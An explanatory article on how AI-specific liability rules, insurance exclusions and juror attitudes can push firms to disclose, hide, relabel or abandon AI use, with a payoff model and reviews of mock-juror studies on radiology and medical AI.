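# Liability Rules Triggered by AI Use and the Incentive to Conceal AI Involvement

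## How legal liability can depend on whether AI was used

Some legal rules expose a firm to more lawsuits, fines or paperwork when an artificial intelligence (AI) system took part in a decision than when people made the same decision alone. Such rules usually exist because one automated system can harm many people at once, often in ways those people cannot see. But if admitting to AI use costs a firm money, the rules may give it a reason not to admit it. The firm might say nothing, call the software something else, hand the work to a contractor, or go back to doing the job by hand. It is hard to establish whether firms do this and whether the law causes it.

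### Basic legal terms

For example, an employer might receive two thousand applications for a supervisor's post and license software that scores each one from 0 to 100. Its recruiters interview the fifty highest scorers. An applicant aged 58 scores 41, is rejected, and suspects that the software gave her a lower score because of her age. The company that built the software is the developer, and the employer that uses it is the deployer.

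Tort law provides remedies for harm that one party wrongfully does to another. Its most familiar branch is negligence, or roughly, carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury the law recognises. The applicant would have to show that the employer chose or checked the software carelessly, and that she would have got further if the employer had taken care. She would probably struggle even to get that far, because courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses.

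Discrimination statutes suit her case better. Some only forbid employers from treating people worse because of age, race or another protected trait. Others also forbid "disparate impact", which means disproportionately screening out a protected group without a good enough business reason, whatever the employer intended. This difference matters a lot for software because a scoring model can disadvantage older people without anyone intending it.

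Strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant took care. Its best-known form is products liability, which lets a person injured by a defective product recover from the commercial seller without showing that the seller was careless. Here, liability would fall more on the developer than on the employer. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

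The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It normally falls on the claimant, which is hard on an applicant who has one email while the scores, the model version and the other 1,999 results are on someone else's servers. A legislature can ease the burden with a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts as true unless the other side disproves it. Courts can also draw their own inferences. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court may infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. A rejection email doesn't support a similar inference, because bias shows only across many applicants and the email looks the same whether the software was biased or fifty people were better qualified.

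A regulatory penalty is money that a firm owes the state for breaking a rule, even if no one was injured. A state attorney general could seek one from an employer that failed to post a required notice, even if the employer's software was fair. Finally, insurance determines who pays. Employment practices liability insurance covers an employer against claims such as discrimination in hiring. If the policy excludes claims that involve AI, the same lawsuit costs the employer far more, even though the law is the same.

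### Four ways AI use can raise a firm's exposure

Instead of using the scoring software, the employer in the example could have had a recruiter read the applications and reject the same applicant. The *liability gap* is the employer's extra expected legal cost when AI involvement is known, compared with the same act done without AI.

The most direct way to make liability depend on AI use is to create a duty or penalty that applies only to AI. Illinois has added two such provisions to its civil rights law. According to the summary on LegiScan, a database of state bills, an employer commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring and other employment decisions, or if it fails to give notice that it is using AI. Whether these provisions apply depends on the *trigger*, the legal definition of which uses of AI are covered. The definition in the Illinois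 General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* is broad. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The scoring software almost certainly qualifies, but a keyword filter that a recruiter set up by hand might not.

The size of the Illinois gap depends on the ordinary rule as much as on the AI rule. The state's general hiring provision forbids acting "on the basis of unlawful discrimination", while the AI provision turns on effects. Read literally, these provisions expose an employer to more liability for accidental bias if it uses software than if it relies on an equally biased recruiter. Federal discrimination law already covers some unintended effects, so the gap was never as wide as the state's wording suggests. In July 2026, a bill to write a disparate-impact standard into the Illinois Human Rights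 Act as a whole was awaiting the governor's signature (Miletich, *Illinois civil rights safeguard bill awaits Pritzker's signature*). If signed, it would narrow the gap without changing the AI provision, by raising employers' liability for recruiters' decisions to match their liability for software.

Other legislatures have attached different duties to AI use. New York City bars employers from using AI hiring tools without a yearly bias audit. Colorado imposed a duty of care on deployers of AI in 2024 and then, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), replaced it with a lighter set of notices and consumer rights.

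A legislature can also make the claimant's case easier to prove without changing the duty. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on defective products, requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. An opaque AI system will often meet the complexity condition where a simple program would not. The directive doesn't help the rejected applicant, because it covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not a lost job. The European Commission proposed a liability directive specific to AI in 2022 but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports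 that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026 and that the centre-right opposed them.

Insurers can write policies so that coverage depends on whether AI was used. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policy, and the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports similar wording in employment practices policies. An employment practices policy would normally cover a bias claim over an AI hiring tool, but with the exclusion, the claim may not be covered by any policy.

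Jurors can make liability depend on AI use even when no rule or contract does. In mock trials of radiologists who missed something on a scan, lay jurors have sided with the patient more often when an AI tool had spotted what the doctor missed. An employer could face the same reaction if a recruiter rejected an applicant whom its software had ranked highly.

### Neutral rules, and rules that only require disclosure

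Technology-neutral liability is the same whether a person, a simple program or an AI system caused the harm. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, also uses a job applicant to argue for this approach: someone who loses a position because of his race suffers the same harm from "a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet, or a poorly designed algorithm". Much existing law already works this way. The Massachusetts attorney general, for example, has issued an advisory on how the state's ordinary consumer protection and discrimination laws apply to AI-assisted operations. Policyholder Pulse lists *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action in federal court in California, among current claims that AI systems produce discriminatory outcomes. Workday sells staff management and recruitment software, so the case closely resembles the running example.

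Liability rules can also fail to be neutral by treating firms more leniently when they use AI. When Air Canada refused a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger, it argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that accepting such excuses would reward firms for replacing people with AI, because AI would cost less and firms would also escape responsibility for its mistakes. The liability gap would then be negative, and firms would have a reason to exaggerate their use of AI. Some legislatures have explicitly ruled out this defence. Under Utah's AI law, AI use is no defence to a breach of consumer protection law, and Colorado's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), has a similar clause.

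Lyons notes that the Utah law also requires firms to disclose when they use generative AI in consumer interactions. A firm that does so owes its customers what it would have owed them if a human had done the work. The European Union's AI Act likewise lets regulators fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions. Both laws penalize the failure to disclose. A firm that discloses its AI use pays nothing extra under the disclosure rule itself, so a pure disclosure rule creates no liability gap and, if anything, gives firms a legal reason to disclose.

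Firms may still disobey a rule that only requires them to disclose AI use. They may dislike the effect of disclosure on customers, not know that the rule applies to them, or find that nobody checks. Fear of added liability for using AI is a poor explanation when a firm stays silent under such a rule, so something else must account for at least part of the silence.

Colorado's new law mostly requires notices, but a deployer must also keep records for three years and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review to a rejected applicant who asks for one. An employer that uses only human recruiters has neither duty under the law. Even a notice alone can indirectly raise an employer's legal costs, because an applicant who learns that software scored her may bring a discrimination claim that she already had but would not otherwise have thought of. A rule that adds no liability on paper can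 therefore still leave a small gap in practice between employers that use AI and those that don't, and rules that leave no gap are rarer than the text of the statutes suggests.

### What a firm can do about the gap

An employer that faces duties like those in Illinois and wants to avoid them has five options, which differ in legality and in how they affect the applicant.

- It can disclose: give the required notice and accept whatever liability follows. This is lawful, and it is the response the legislature wanted.
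- It can conceal, which means withholding or denying AI use that a rule requires it to disclose. This is unlawful by definition. Where no rule requires disclosure, silence is ordinarily lawful and does not count as concealment, though a false answer to a court, a regulator or an insurer can be a wrong of its own.
- It can relabel: describe or rearrange its AI use so that it falls outside the trigger. If recruiters really do start reading every application and the software only sorts files, the employer has changed its practice and may be within the law. If the recruiters go on following the scores and only the job description changes, the relabelling is concealment with better paperwork.
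- It can move the use elsewhere, to a recruitment agency, a foreign affiliate or employees who run applications through their own AI accounts. Moving the work is often lawful. Whether the legal duty moves with it is a separate matter, and an employer that guesses wrong ends up in breach.
- It can abandon the tool because of its legal or market cost and go back to reading applications by hand. This is lawful almost everywhere.

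Lyons predicts that companies will respond by abandoning AI, because litigation risk makes them hesitate to deploy it, including where it might have reduced discrimination. If a company instead conceals its use of AI, the software keeps scoring applicants, who lose the notice that would have prompted them to ask questions. When an employer posts no notice, an outsider can't easily tell whether it has abandoned AI or concealed it.

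### The question of cause

If an inspector finds the employer scoring applicants with AI and giving no notice, the liability gap is one of several possible explanations. Managers may have expected a notice to bring claims that would cost more than the risk of a fine.

The managers may have worried that good candidates would refuse to apply to a firm that lets software judge them. The loss of customers, trust or price that follows from disclosing AI use, apart from any legal cost, is the *disclosure penalty*. It would remain even if every AI liability rule were repealed. Or the human resources department may have read a vague definition and concluded that its tool was an ordinary filter, in which case nobody was hiding anything. Or the managers may have thought that no inspector would ever come. The chance that undisclosed AI use is discovered is the *detection probability*. A low detection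 probability differs from the other causes because it makes hiding AI use less risky without supplying a motive to hide it. Even a weak motive is then enough, such as avoiding the nuisance of drafting the notice.

The right remedy depends on why a firm didn't disclose its AI use. If the firm was avoiding the extra liability that AI use brings, a legislature could make liability the same with or without AI, or reward firms that disclose. Those changes would do little about a firm that fears its customers' reaction, and nothing about one that misread the legal definition of AI. Clearer drafting would help with the firm that misread the definition, and more inspections would help with a firm that didn't expect to be inspected.

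The causal question is whether adding liability for AI use makes firms less willing to admit to it when market reaction, definitions and enforcement are held fixed. Legislatures are unlikely to test this directly. One statute usually sets the duty, the definition and the enforcement budget together, and successful concealment leaves no record to count. Researchers can instead look for cases where the competing explanations predict different behaviour. For example, a firm that promotes its AI in advertisements but denies using it in a regulatory filing is probably reacting to the law, because a firm afraid of its customers would do the reverse.

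## The choice between disclosing AI use, hiding it, relabelling it and giving it up

Liability, customers, inspections and vague definitions each affect a firm's choice differently, and a small model makes the differences easier to see. Take the employer with the scoring software and suppose that it cares only about expected money. Six quantities matter:

- B is the gain from using AI instead of doing the same work by hand.
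- W is the liability gap.
- M is the disclosure penalty.
- q is the detection probability.
- c is the cost of hiding, such as keeping the tool out of emails and training recruiters not to mention it.
- F is the added sanction for concealment, on top of what the employer would have owed anyway.

The model leaves out moving the work to a contractor, because the hard question there is who then bears W.

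### Disclosing, hiding or giving up

An employer that discloses its AI use keeps the gain B and bears both costs, so it earns B − W − M. An employer that hides its AI use always pays c and, if caught, which happens with probability q, also owes W + M and the sanction F. It therefore earns B − c − q(W + M + F) on average. An employer that gives up AI earns 0, because B is the gain over doing the job by hand.

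Comparing hiding with disclosing, B cancels. Hiding is better when W + M > c + q(W + M + F), which rearranges to

(1 − q)(W + M) > c + qF

The left side is the cost the employer expects to avoid by hiding its AI use, and the right side is the cost it expects to incur by trying to hide it. The AI's usefulness affects only whether the employer uses it.

Suppose that, in thousands of dollars, B = 100, W = 60, M = 20 and c = 5, and that q = 0.1. Disclosing earns the employer 20, while hiding earns 100 − 5 − 0.1 × 80 = 87 if there is no sanction for concealment. To make disclosure the better choice, the sanction F must exceed (0.9 × 80 − 5) / 0.1 = 670, which is almost seven times what the software is worth to the employer.

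If the legislature makes liability technology-neutral, W = 0, but F must still exceed 130 because the employer wants to avoid losing applicants. Neutral liability alone therefore doesn't end hiding, though it greatly reduces the sanction needed to deter it. At a detection probability of 0.1, each extra $1,000 of liability gap requires another $9,000 of sanction.

More detection has a larger effect than either change. With W back at 60 and q = 0.5, F needs to exceed only 70.

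A heavy sanction can also lead the employer to drop the software. If W = 90 and F = 900, disclosing earns −10 and hiding earns −6, so the employer goes back to reading applications by hand. The sanction alone can't cause this, because disclosing is profitable whenever B is larger than W + M, whatever the value of F. An employer that gained 120 from the same software would earn 10 by disclosing and 14 by hiding, so it would hide. At these values of W and F, the law removes the less valuable uses of AI and leaves the more valuable ones in place but undisclosed.

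### Adding a nominal reviewer

Suppose the employer can also hire someone to click "approve" on each score, and then argue that a person made the decision. The reviewer costs 15. In 30% of cases, a regulator or court decides that the use still met the trigger, and the employer bears W and M as if it had disclosed. Relabelling earns 100 − 15 − 0.3 × 80 = 61. This assumes that a failed attempt brings no added sanction, since the employer acted openly on a mistaken reading of the law.

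| Case (q = 0.1 unless stated) | Disclose | Hide | Relabel | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 60, F = 0 | 20 | 87 | 61 | Hide |
| W = 60, F = 300 | 20 | 57 | 61 | Relabel |
| W = 60, F = 700 | 20 | 17 | 61 | Relabel |
| W = 60, F = 100, q = 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 61 | Relabel |
| W = 90, F = 900 | −10 | −6 | 52 | Relabel |
| W = 0, F = 0 | 80 | 93 | 79 | Hide |
| W = 0, F = 150 | 80 | 78 | 79 | Disclose |

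Once F passes 260, the employer switches from hiding its AI use to relabelling it. Raising F further changes nothing, because relabelling doesn't expose the employer to F. The sanction of 670 that seemed to produce disclosure now leads the employer to add a nominal human reviewer instead. Better detection also leads to relabelling, and the employer that gave up AI at W = 90 would relabel too.

With these numbers, disclosure is the best choice only when W is close to zero and F is moderately high. A legislature that kept W at 60 would have to write a trigger that caught more than 81% of nominal reviewers, or make the reviewer's job demanding enough to cost more than 56, in which case the review might be genuine.

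If F also applied to failed relabelling, relabelling would earn 61 − 0.3F, which is always less than the 87 − 0.1F from hiding, and the employer would go back to hiding until F reached 670. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* reaches a similar conclusion for law enforcement in general. When offenders have several ways to avoid punishment and the state can punish only some of them, deterring those doesn't necessarily reduce overall avoidance or deter the original offence. It can be better to leave some punishable avoidance unpunished.

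### When a serious harm occurs

So far q, the probability of detection, has been the same whether or not anything went wrong. In practice, an injury brings lawyers who can demand records. Suppose the AI use carries a 10% chance of a serious harm, and the whole liability gap comes from the extra 600 in liability if that harm occurs, or 60 on average. If the chance of discovery is 5% when nothing happens and 55% after a harm, the average probability of detection is still 10%.

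The employer now expects to pay 55% of the liability gap when it hides, instead of 10%, because the detection rate is high when the liability arises. Hiding earns 100 − 5 − 33 − 0.1 × (20 + F), or 60 − 0.1F. The sanction needed for disclosure falls from 670 to 400 without any extra inspections. Relabelling also earns less if courts look harder at a nominal reviewer after somebody is hurt. If they rejected the arrangement in 80% of such cases, while the overall failure rate stayed at 30%, relabelling would earn 31, which is still more than disclosing earns.

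After the harm, the employer also has to decide whether to confess. It has already had the benefit of the software, and it now owes 620 plus F if anyone finds out. Confessing makes that payment certain, so the employer will keep quiet unless the law reduces the amount for those who come forward. It also has more reason to destroy evidence than it had before the harm. At F = 400, cutting the chance of discovery by one percentage point is now worth about $10,200 to the employer, up from $4,800.

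Hiding AI use is probably more common where AI causes harms that nobody investigates, such as an unfair rejection, than where it causes crashes.

### Why silence may not give a firm away

In the model, outsiders treat a silent firm as if it used no AI. A well-known argument in economics holds that they should treat it as if it did. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards for free. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller can't gain from vagueness, so he states the true number. Economists call this unraveling,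 because each seller with something slightly better to report has a reason to disclose it, until only the worst stay silent.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters.

In hiring, unraveling would mean that employers relying on recruiters alone advertise the fact, and applicants infer that the others use AI. Silence would then cost an employer M anyway, but not W, because an applicant can avoid an employer on suspicion while a court needs evidence. If hiding saves only W, the sanction needed to induce disclosure falls from 670 to 490. Even complete unraveling among applicants would therefore leave much of the incentive to hide.

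Complete unraveling is also unlikely. Milgrom points out that his result requires that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He suggests a variation in which the buyer can't tell how many pieces of data the salesman has, but doesn't analyze it. AI use is closer to that variation. An outsider doesn't know whether the employer has anything to disclose, and the employer may not know either if its staff use AI through personal accounts. An employer that doesn't use AI can say so, but this is hard to prove, so outsiders can't easily distinguish its statement from a false one.

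People also infer less from silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average. Job applicants get very little such feedback, since few ever learn whether AI screened them.

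Firms with nothing to be ashamed of sometimes stay silent too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that silence can be the safer course for a firm that is unsure what its audience prefers, and cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings. Some customers like AI and others don't, so an employer with a good human process might not advertise it. Proof of quality may not remove the disclosure penalty either. In *When Life Gives You AI*, by Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), participants who had full information about the quality of the AI systems on offer still delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Everyone in that experiment knew that AI was involved, so it concerned disclosure of an AI system's quality rather than disclosure of its use.

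Penalties for nondisclosure can make silence more attractive. In *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) studies a seller who owes damages if buyers later learn that he withheld an estimate of the asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages rise or as he becomes more likely to get caught. In the employer's case, by contrast, a higher F or q always makes disclosure more attractive relative to hiding.

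The difference probably lies in how the audience responds. A buyer who expects compensation for a hidden defect will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. A fine paid to the state doesn't compensate customers, so Dye's result fits best where F is damages paid to the people who weren't told. But a fine might still have some of this effect if customers reason that no sensible firm would risk it, and so trust silent firms more. *No news is good news* (2016) describes something similar in company reporting. The threat of litigation pushes managers to disclose bad news early, investors come to read silence as a good sign, and managers with moderately good news stop announcing it.

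### Spending more to stay hidden

The model also treats q as fixed, though a firm can spend money to lower it. The standard economic theory of enforcement, dating back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, favours large fines and a small chance of detection because raising fines costs less than hiring inspectors. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, shows that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one when offenders can spend money to avoid detection. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) add that a higher fine increases such spending and so lowers the probability of detection, which may make a more serious offence profitable. In their model, the fine works as intended if it rises more steeply with the seriousness of the offence.

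Suppose the employer halves its chance of discovery each time it doubles its spending on hiding, starting from 10% at a cost of 5. Faced with the sanction of 670, it would raise its spending to about 19 and cut the chance of discovery to about 2.6%. Hiding would then earn about 61, compared with 20 from disclosing. Disclosure would be the better choice only if the sanction exceeded 3,120.

*Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) explains why punishing the cover-up doesn't easily solve this. A penalty for securities fraud deters some fraud but gives the remaining fraudsters more reason to conceal it. A penalty for concealing fraud likewise gives those who still conceal it more reason to hide the concealment, and so on. Each further layer of cover-up should in principle carry a heavier penalty than the one before, but investigators can hardly tell the layers apart, and Sanchirico finds that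 the US federal sentencing guidelines suggest lower penalties for the later ones. In the employer's case, F punishes failing to post the notice, but it also gives people more reason to delete the emails that show why it wasn't posted.

Sanchirico would rather make concealment less productive, so that the same effort reduces the chance of detection by less. One of his examples is encouraging employees to keep their own copies of documents, which they can later trade for leniency, so that a firm gains less by destroying the originals. For AI use, a copy of the logs held outside the employer's control would have much the same effect.

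He also warns that merely making concealment harder can lead people to try harder. In the numerical example, if the employer had to spend twice as much to lower the detection probability to any given level, it would respond to a sanction of 670 by spending about 27 instead of 19, even though hiding would be less profitable. If extra spending had no effect on detection, the employer would not spend it, and the original threshold of 670 would apply again.

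### A model of AI disclosure on content platforms

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) analyses the disclosure of AI use on a platform that, like YouTube, takes a share of what creators earn. Each creator can make content by hand, use AI and label it, or use AI and hide it. Human-made content has a quality of 1. AI content costs less to make and has a quality of v, which may be above or below 1.

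Viewers value labelled AI content at a fraction f of its quality. This fraction is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across creators, because some audiences mind AI much more than others. The platform's detector is right with probability β, which is above one half. If it catches a creator hiding AI use, viewers apply a further discount k and the platform imposes a penalty p. If the detector misses the AI use, viewers value the content in full.

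Production costs and the platform's share affect both ways of using AI equally, so the choice between them depends on what viewers see. Labelled content earns fv. Hidden content earns, on average, β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v. A creator therefore discloses when

f > [(1 − β)v − βp] / [(1 − βk)v]

In the paper's illustration, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. With no penalty, creators who use AI hide it unless their audience keeps at least 77% of its regard for labelled work. A higher penalty lowers that cutoff.

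The paper's formulas also give the share of creators who make each of the three choices. Suppose the platform takes 30%, human content costs 0.5 to make, AI halves that cost and v = 1.5. The platform's most profitable penalty is then about 0.31, on a scale where human-made content is worth 1. At that penalty, about 32% of creators use no AI, 21% use it and hide it, and 47% disclose it. The creators who hide it fall between the other two groups in how hostile their audiences are to AI. Those with the most hostile audiences avoid AI because they would lose too much even if only a fraction of it were detected, while those with tolerant audiences lose little by disclosing it.

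Wu and colleagues find that the platform's best penalty for hiding AI use changes as AI improves. While AI content is only moderately good, a high penalty keeps anyone from hiding it. As AI gets better, the platform sets an intermediate penalty and tolerates some concealment, since eliminating it would also drive away valuable content. Once AI is good enough that nobody works by hand, the best penalty is zero. A disclosure mandate raises the platform's profit only when the quality of AI content and its cost advantage are both moderate. The mandate always increases transparency and reduces creators' total earnings. It also lowers overall content quality when AI outperforms people and the mandate discourages its use.

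These results describe a business that takes a share of revenue, whereas a legislature might well accept less content in return for more honesty. The model has no liability term, so creators hide AI only because of how viewers respond. This is the case of W = 0 and M > 0, and it confirms that plenty of concealment can remain when liability is neutral. The model also assumes that hiding AI takes no money or effort, that creators cannot relabel it, and that viewers never become suspicious of unlabelled content. The last assumption probably overstates the reward for hiding, at least on platforms where everyone expects AI. But a detector that is right more than half the time makes hiding riskier than it would be for the employer, whose rejected applicants see only an email.

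### Separating the possible causes

An employer's choice between hiding and disclosing AI use depends on W and M only through their sum. An employer facing 60 in liability and 20 in lost applicants makes the same choice as one facing 20 in liability and 60 in lost applicants. Even an accurate count of silent firms therefore can't show which cost led them to hide their AI use. To find out, researchers need a change that affects only one of the two costs.

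| Change, with everything else held fixed | If firms fear liability | If firms fear customers | If firms misread the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability becomes the same with or without AI | More disclosure | No change | No change |
| Filings become secret from the public but usable in court | No change | More disclosure | No change |
| Filings stay public but courts can't use them as evidence | More disclosure | No change | No change |
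| The regulator publishes clear examples of covered tools | Little change, or more relabelling | Little change, or more relabelling | More disclosure |

The Illinois disparate-impact bill may come close to the first of these changes, since it would reduce W without changing the AI notice rule. If fear of liability explains why some employers don't post notices, more should post them once the bill takes effect. The third change would be a less clean test, because a public filing could still alert an applicant who then finds other evidence for her lawsuit.

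Inspections don't appear in the table because a surprise increase in them should change a firm's behaviour whichever of the two fears it has. But the employer in the example would respond by relabelling, so a researcher who counted only notices would wrongly conclude that the inspections had failed. A better measure would also count new reviewers and cancelled software contracts.

A firm that misread the trigger does not try to hide its tool, and its staff may openly call the tool AI in purchase orders and emails. If firms instead understand the trigger and want to avoid it, their tools should cluster just outside the rule's definition soon after the rule takes effect.

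Experiments show that other people's reactions can change how people use AI even when no liability is at stake. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when others could observe how much they used it, even though their performance suffered. When the same workers later rated other people's profiles, they marked someone down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting an answer wrong. So if a firm subject to an AI liability rule hides or abandons its AI use, that alone is poor evidence that liability was the cause.

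Whom a firm hides its AI use from helps show why it hides it. For example, a firm may advertise its AI but tell a regulator in a filing that it uses none. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who conceal their AI use from managers while discussing it freely with peers. That pattern fits a fear of being judged by particular people much better than ignorance of what counts as AI.

Uncertainty about what to disclose can look much like concealment to an outsider. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, 16 workers (39%) disclosed AI use only if the client asked, and three (7%) said they would not disclose it at all. Many of the first group saw no need to mention something so common. They also believed that clients could end a contract or demand a refund over AI use the clients considered inappropriate, so a worker might have both innocent and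 self-interested reasons for silence. Asking directly helps to separate workers who will answer truthfully from those determined to hide their AI use, who would have to lie.

All of these tests need a measure of AI use that doesn't depend on disclosure. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, shows why. Its basic model predicts that papers disclosing AI use will have more authors on average, because a team's statement doesn't reveal which member used the tool. In the raw data, however, single-author papers included disclosures more often than papers by teams of any size. The model could be wrong about how authors decide what to disclose, or people working alone could simply use AI more. The study's tests can't separate differences in disclosure from differences in use. A study of firms would have the same problem unless it could check notices against something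 like software purchases or vendors' customer records.

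## How much AI involvement adds to liability

The $60,000 liability gap in the model was an assumption. Real figures are hard to get because courts have decided few negligence cases involving medical AI, and most malpractice claims settle out of public view. Researchers have instead asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. AI exclusions in insurance policies can also add to a firm's costs, regardless of how juries view AI use.

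### Mock jurors and the missed scan

The most useful experiment for measuring the gap is by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In it, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Participants who answered "no" were counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who did so in each version.

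| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When AI caught the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than with no AI. When AI also missed it, the share was about 6 points lower than with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). With roughly 130 people reading each version, the data are compatible with anything from an 18-point fall to a 6-point rise.

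The asymmetry makes some sense, because a correct alarm is evidence that the bleed was visible and that the radiologist was alerted to it. But jurors may also trust the software too much. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect", and sympathize more with a radiologist who disagrees with it once they know it makes mistakes.

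The error rates in the experiment support this explanation. In the bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false lowered the share siding with the patient to 48.8%, not significantly different from the share with no AI. The same information had much less effect in the cancer case.

When few scans are abnormal, even good software can have a false alarm rate of 50%, meaning that half of its alarms are wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software catches 27 of them but also flags 29 of the 970 healthy scans (3%). More than half of its alarms are then false, although it is right about 97% of all scans. A radiologist's liability for overriding an alarm may therefore depend on whether the jury hears how often the alarms are false.

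### Reading the scan twice

The same research group published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, and missed the bleed both times.

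The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist read it twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the share when no AI was involved. That share comes from the earlier experiment, since the follow-up had no version without AI. The follow-up also didn't test cases where the radiologist reads twice and the AI misses the bleed too.

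A hospital can use double reading to shrink the liability gap without hiding anything, but this takes more of the radiologist's time. Always deferring to the software also has drawbacks. Baird warns in the Penn State article that fear of liability discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then undergo needless follow-up tests.

### The same treatment with and without AI support

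Other experiments test how AI advice affects judgments of a treatment rather than a diagnosis. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a physician choosing a dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

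Participants rated either dose 1.22 points higher when AI had recommended it. They rated the standard dose 5.77 with AI support and 4.55 when AI had recommended the larger dose. They rated the larger dose 5.09 with AI support and 3.87 without it. Participants judged rejecting unusual AI advice no more reasonable than accepting it, although legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would punish doctors for following such advice.

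Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American adults in 2023 and found the same pattern. But the benefit of agreeing with the AI was only 0.42 points for either dose, about a third of its earlier size. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two survey panels may have differed.

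Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians rated the larger dose 0.76 points higher when AI had recommended it. So experts respond to AI advice too, although these hospital physicians don't necessarily testify in court.

Because the hospital already used the software in both of these experiments, neither experiment can show whether a physician with no AI would have been better off, as Tobia and colleagues acknowledge. Bernstein's first experiment included such a physician, so it comes closest to measuring the liability gap as defined here.

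### From an invented case to a lawsuit

Participants in these studies read a short description and answer a question, while real jurors hear far more detail, including experts for each side who disagree about what the software's result meant, and then deliberate with each other. The radiology question covered only whether the doctor took enough care. In a real case, the patient must also prove that the mistake caused the injury, and the jury must decide the damages.

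Group decisions could make the effect of AI larger than the individual answers suggest. In the brain bleed case, if twelve jurors thought like the participants, the chance that at least seven would initially side with the patient is about 56% with no AI and 92% if AI caught the bleed. If juries usually reach the verdict that most members favoured at the start, a 17-point difference between individuals becomes a 36-point difference between verdicts. But a good defence expert might remove most of the difference by explaining false alarms.

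AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an average payment of $344,197 in radiology claims between 2010 and 2025. Based on that average, the extra liability from an overridden alarm would be about $57,000 per claim using the individual answers, or $124,000 using the twelve-juror calculation. These very rough figures assume that AI changes only who wins, but jurors who are angrier at the radiologist might also award more.

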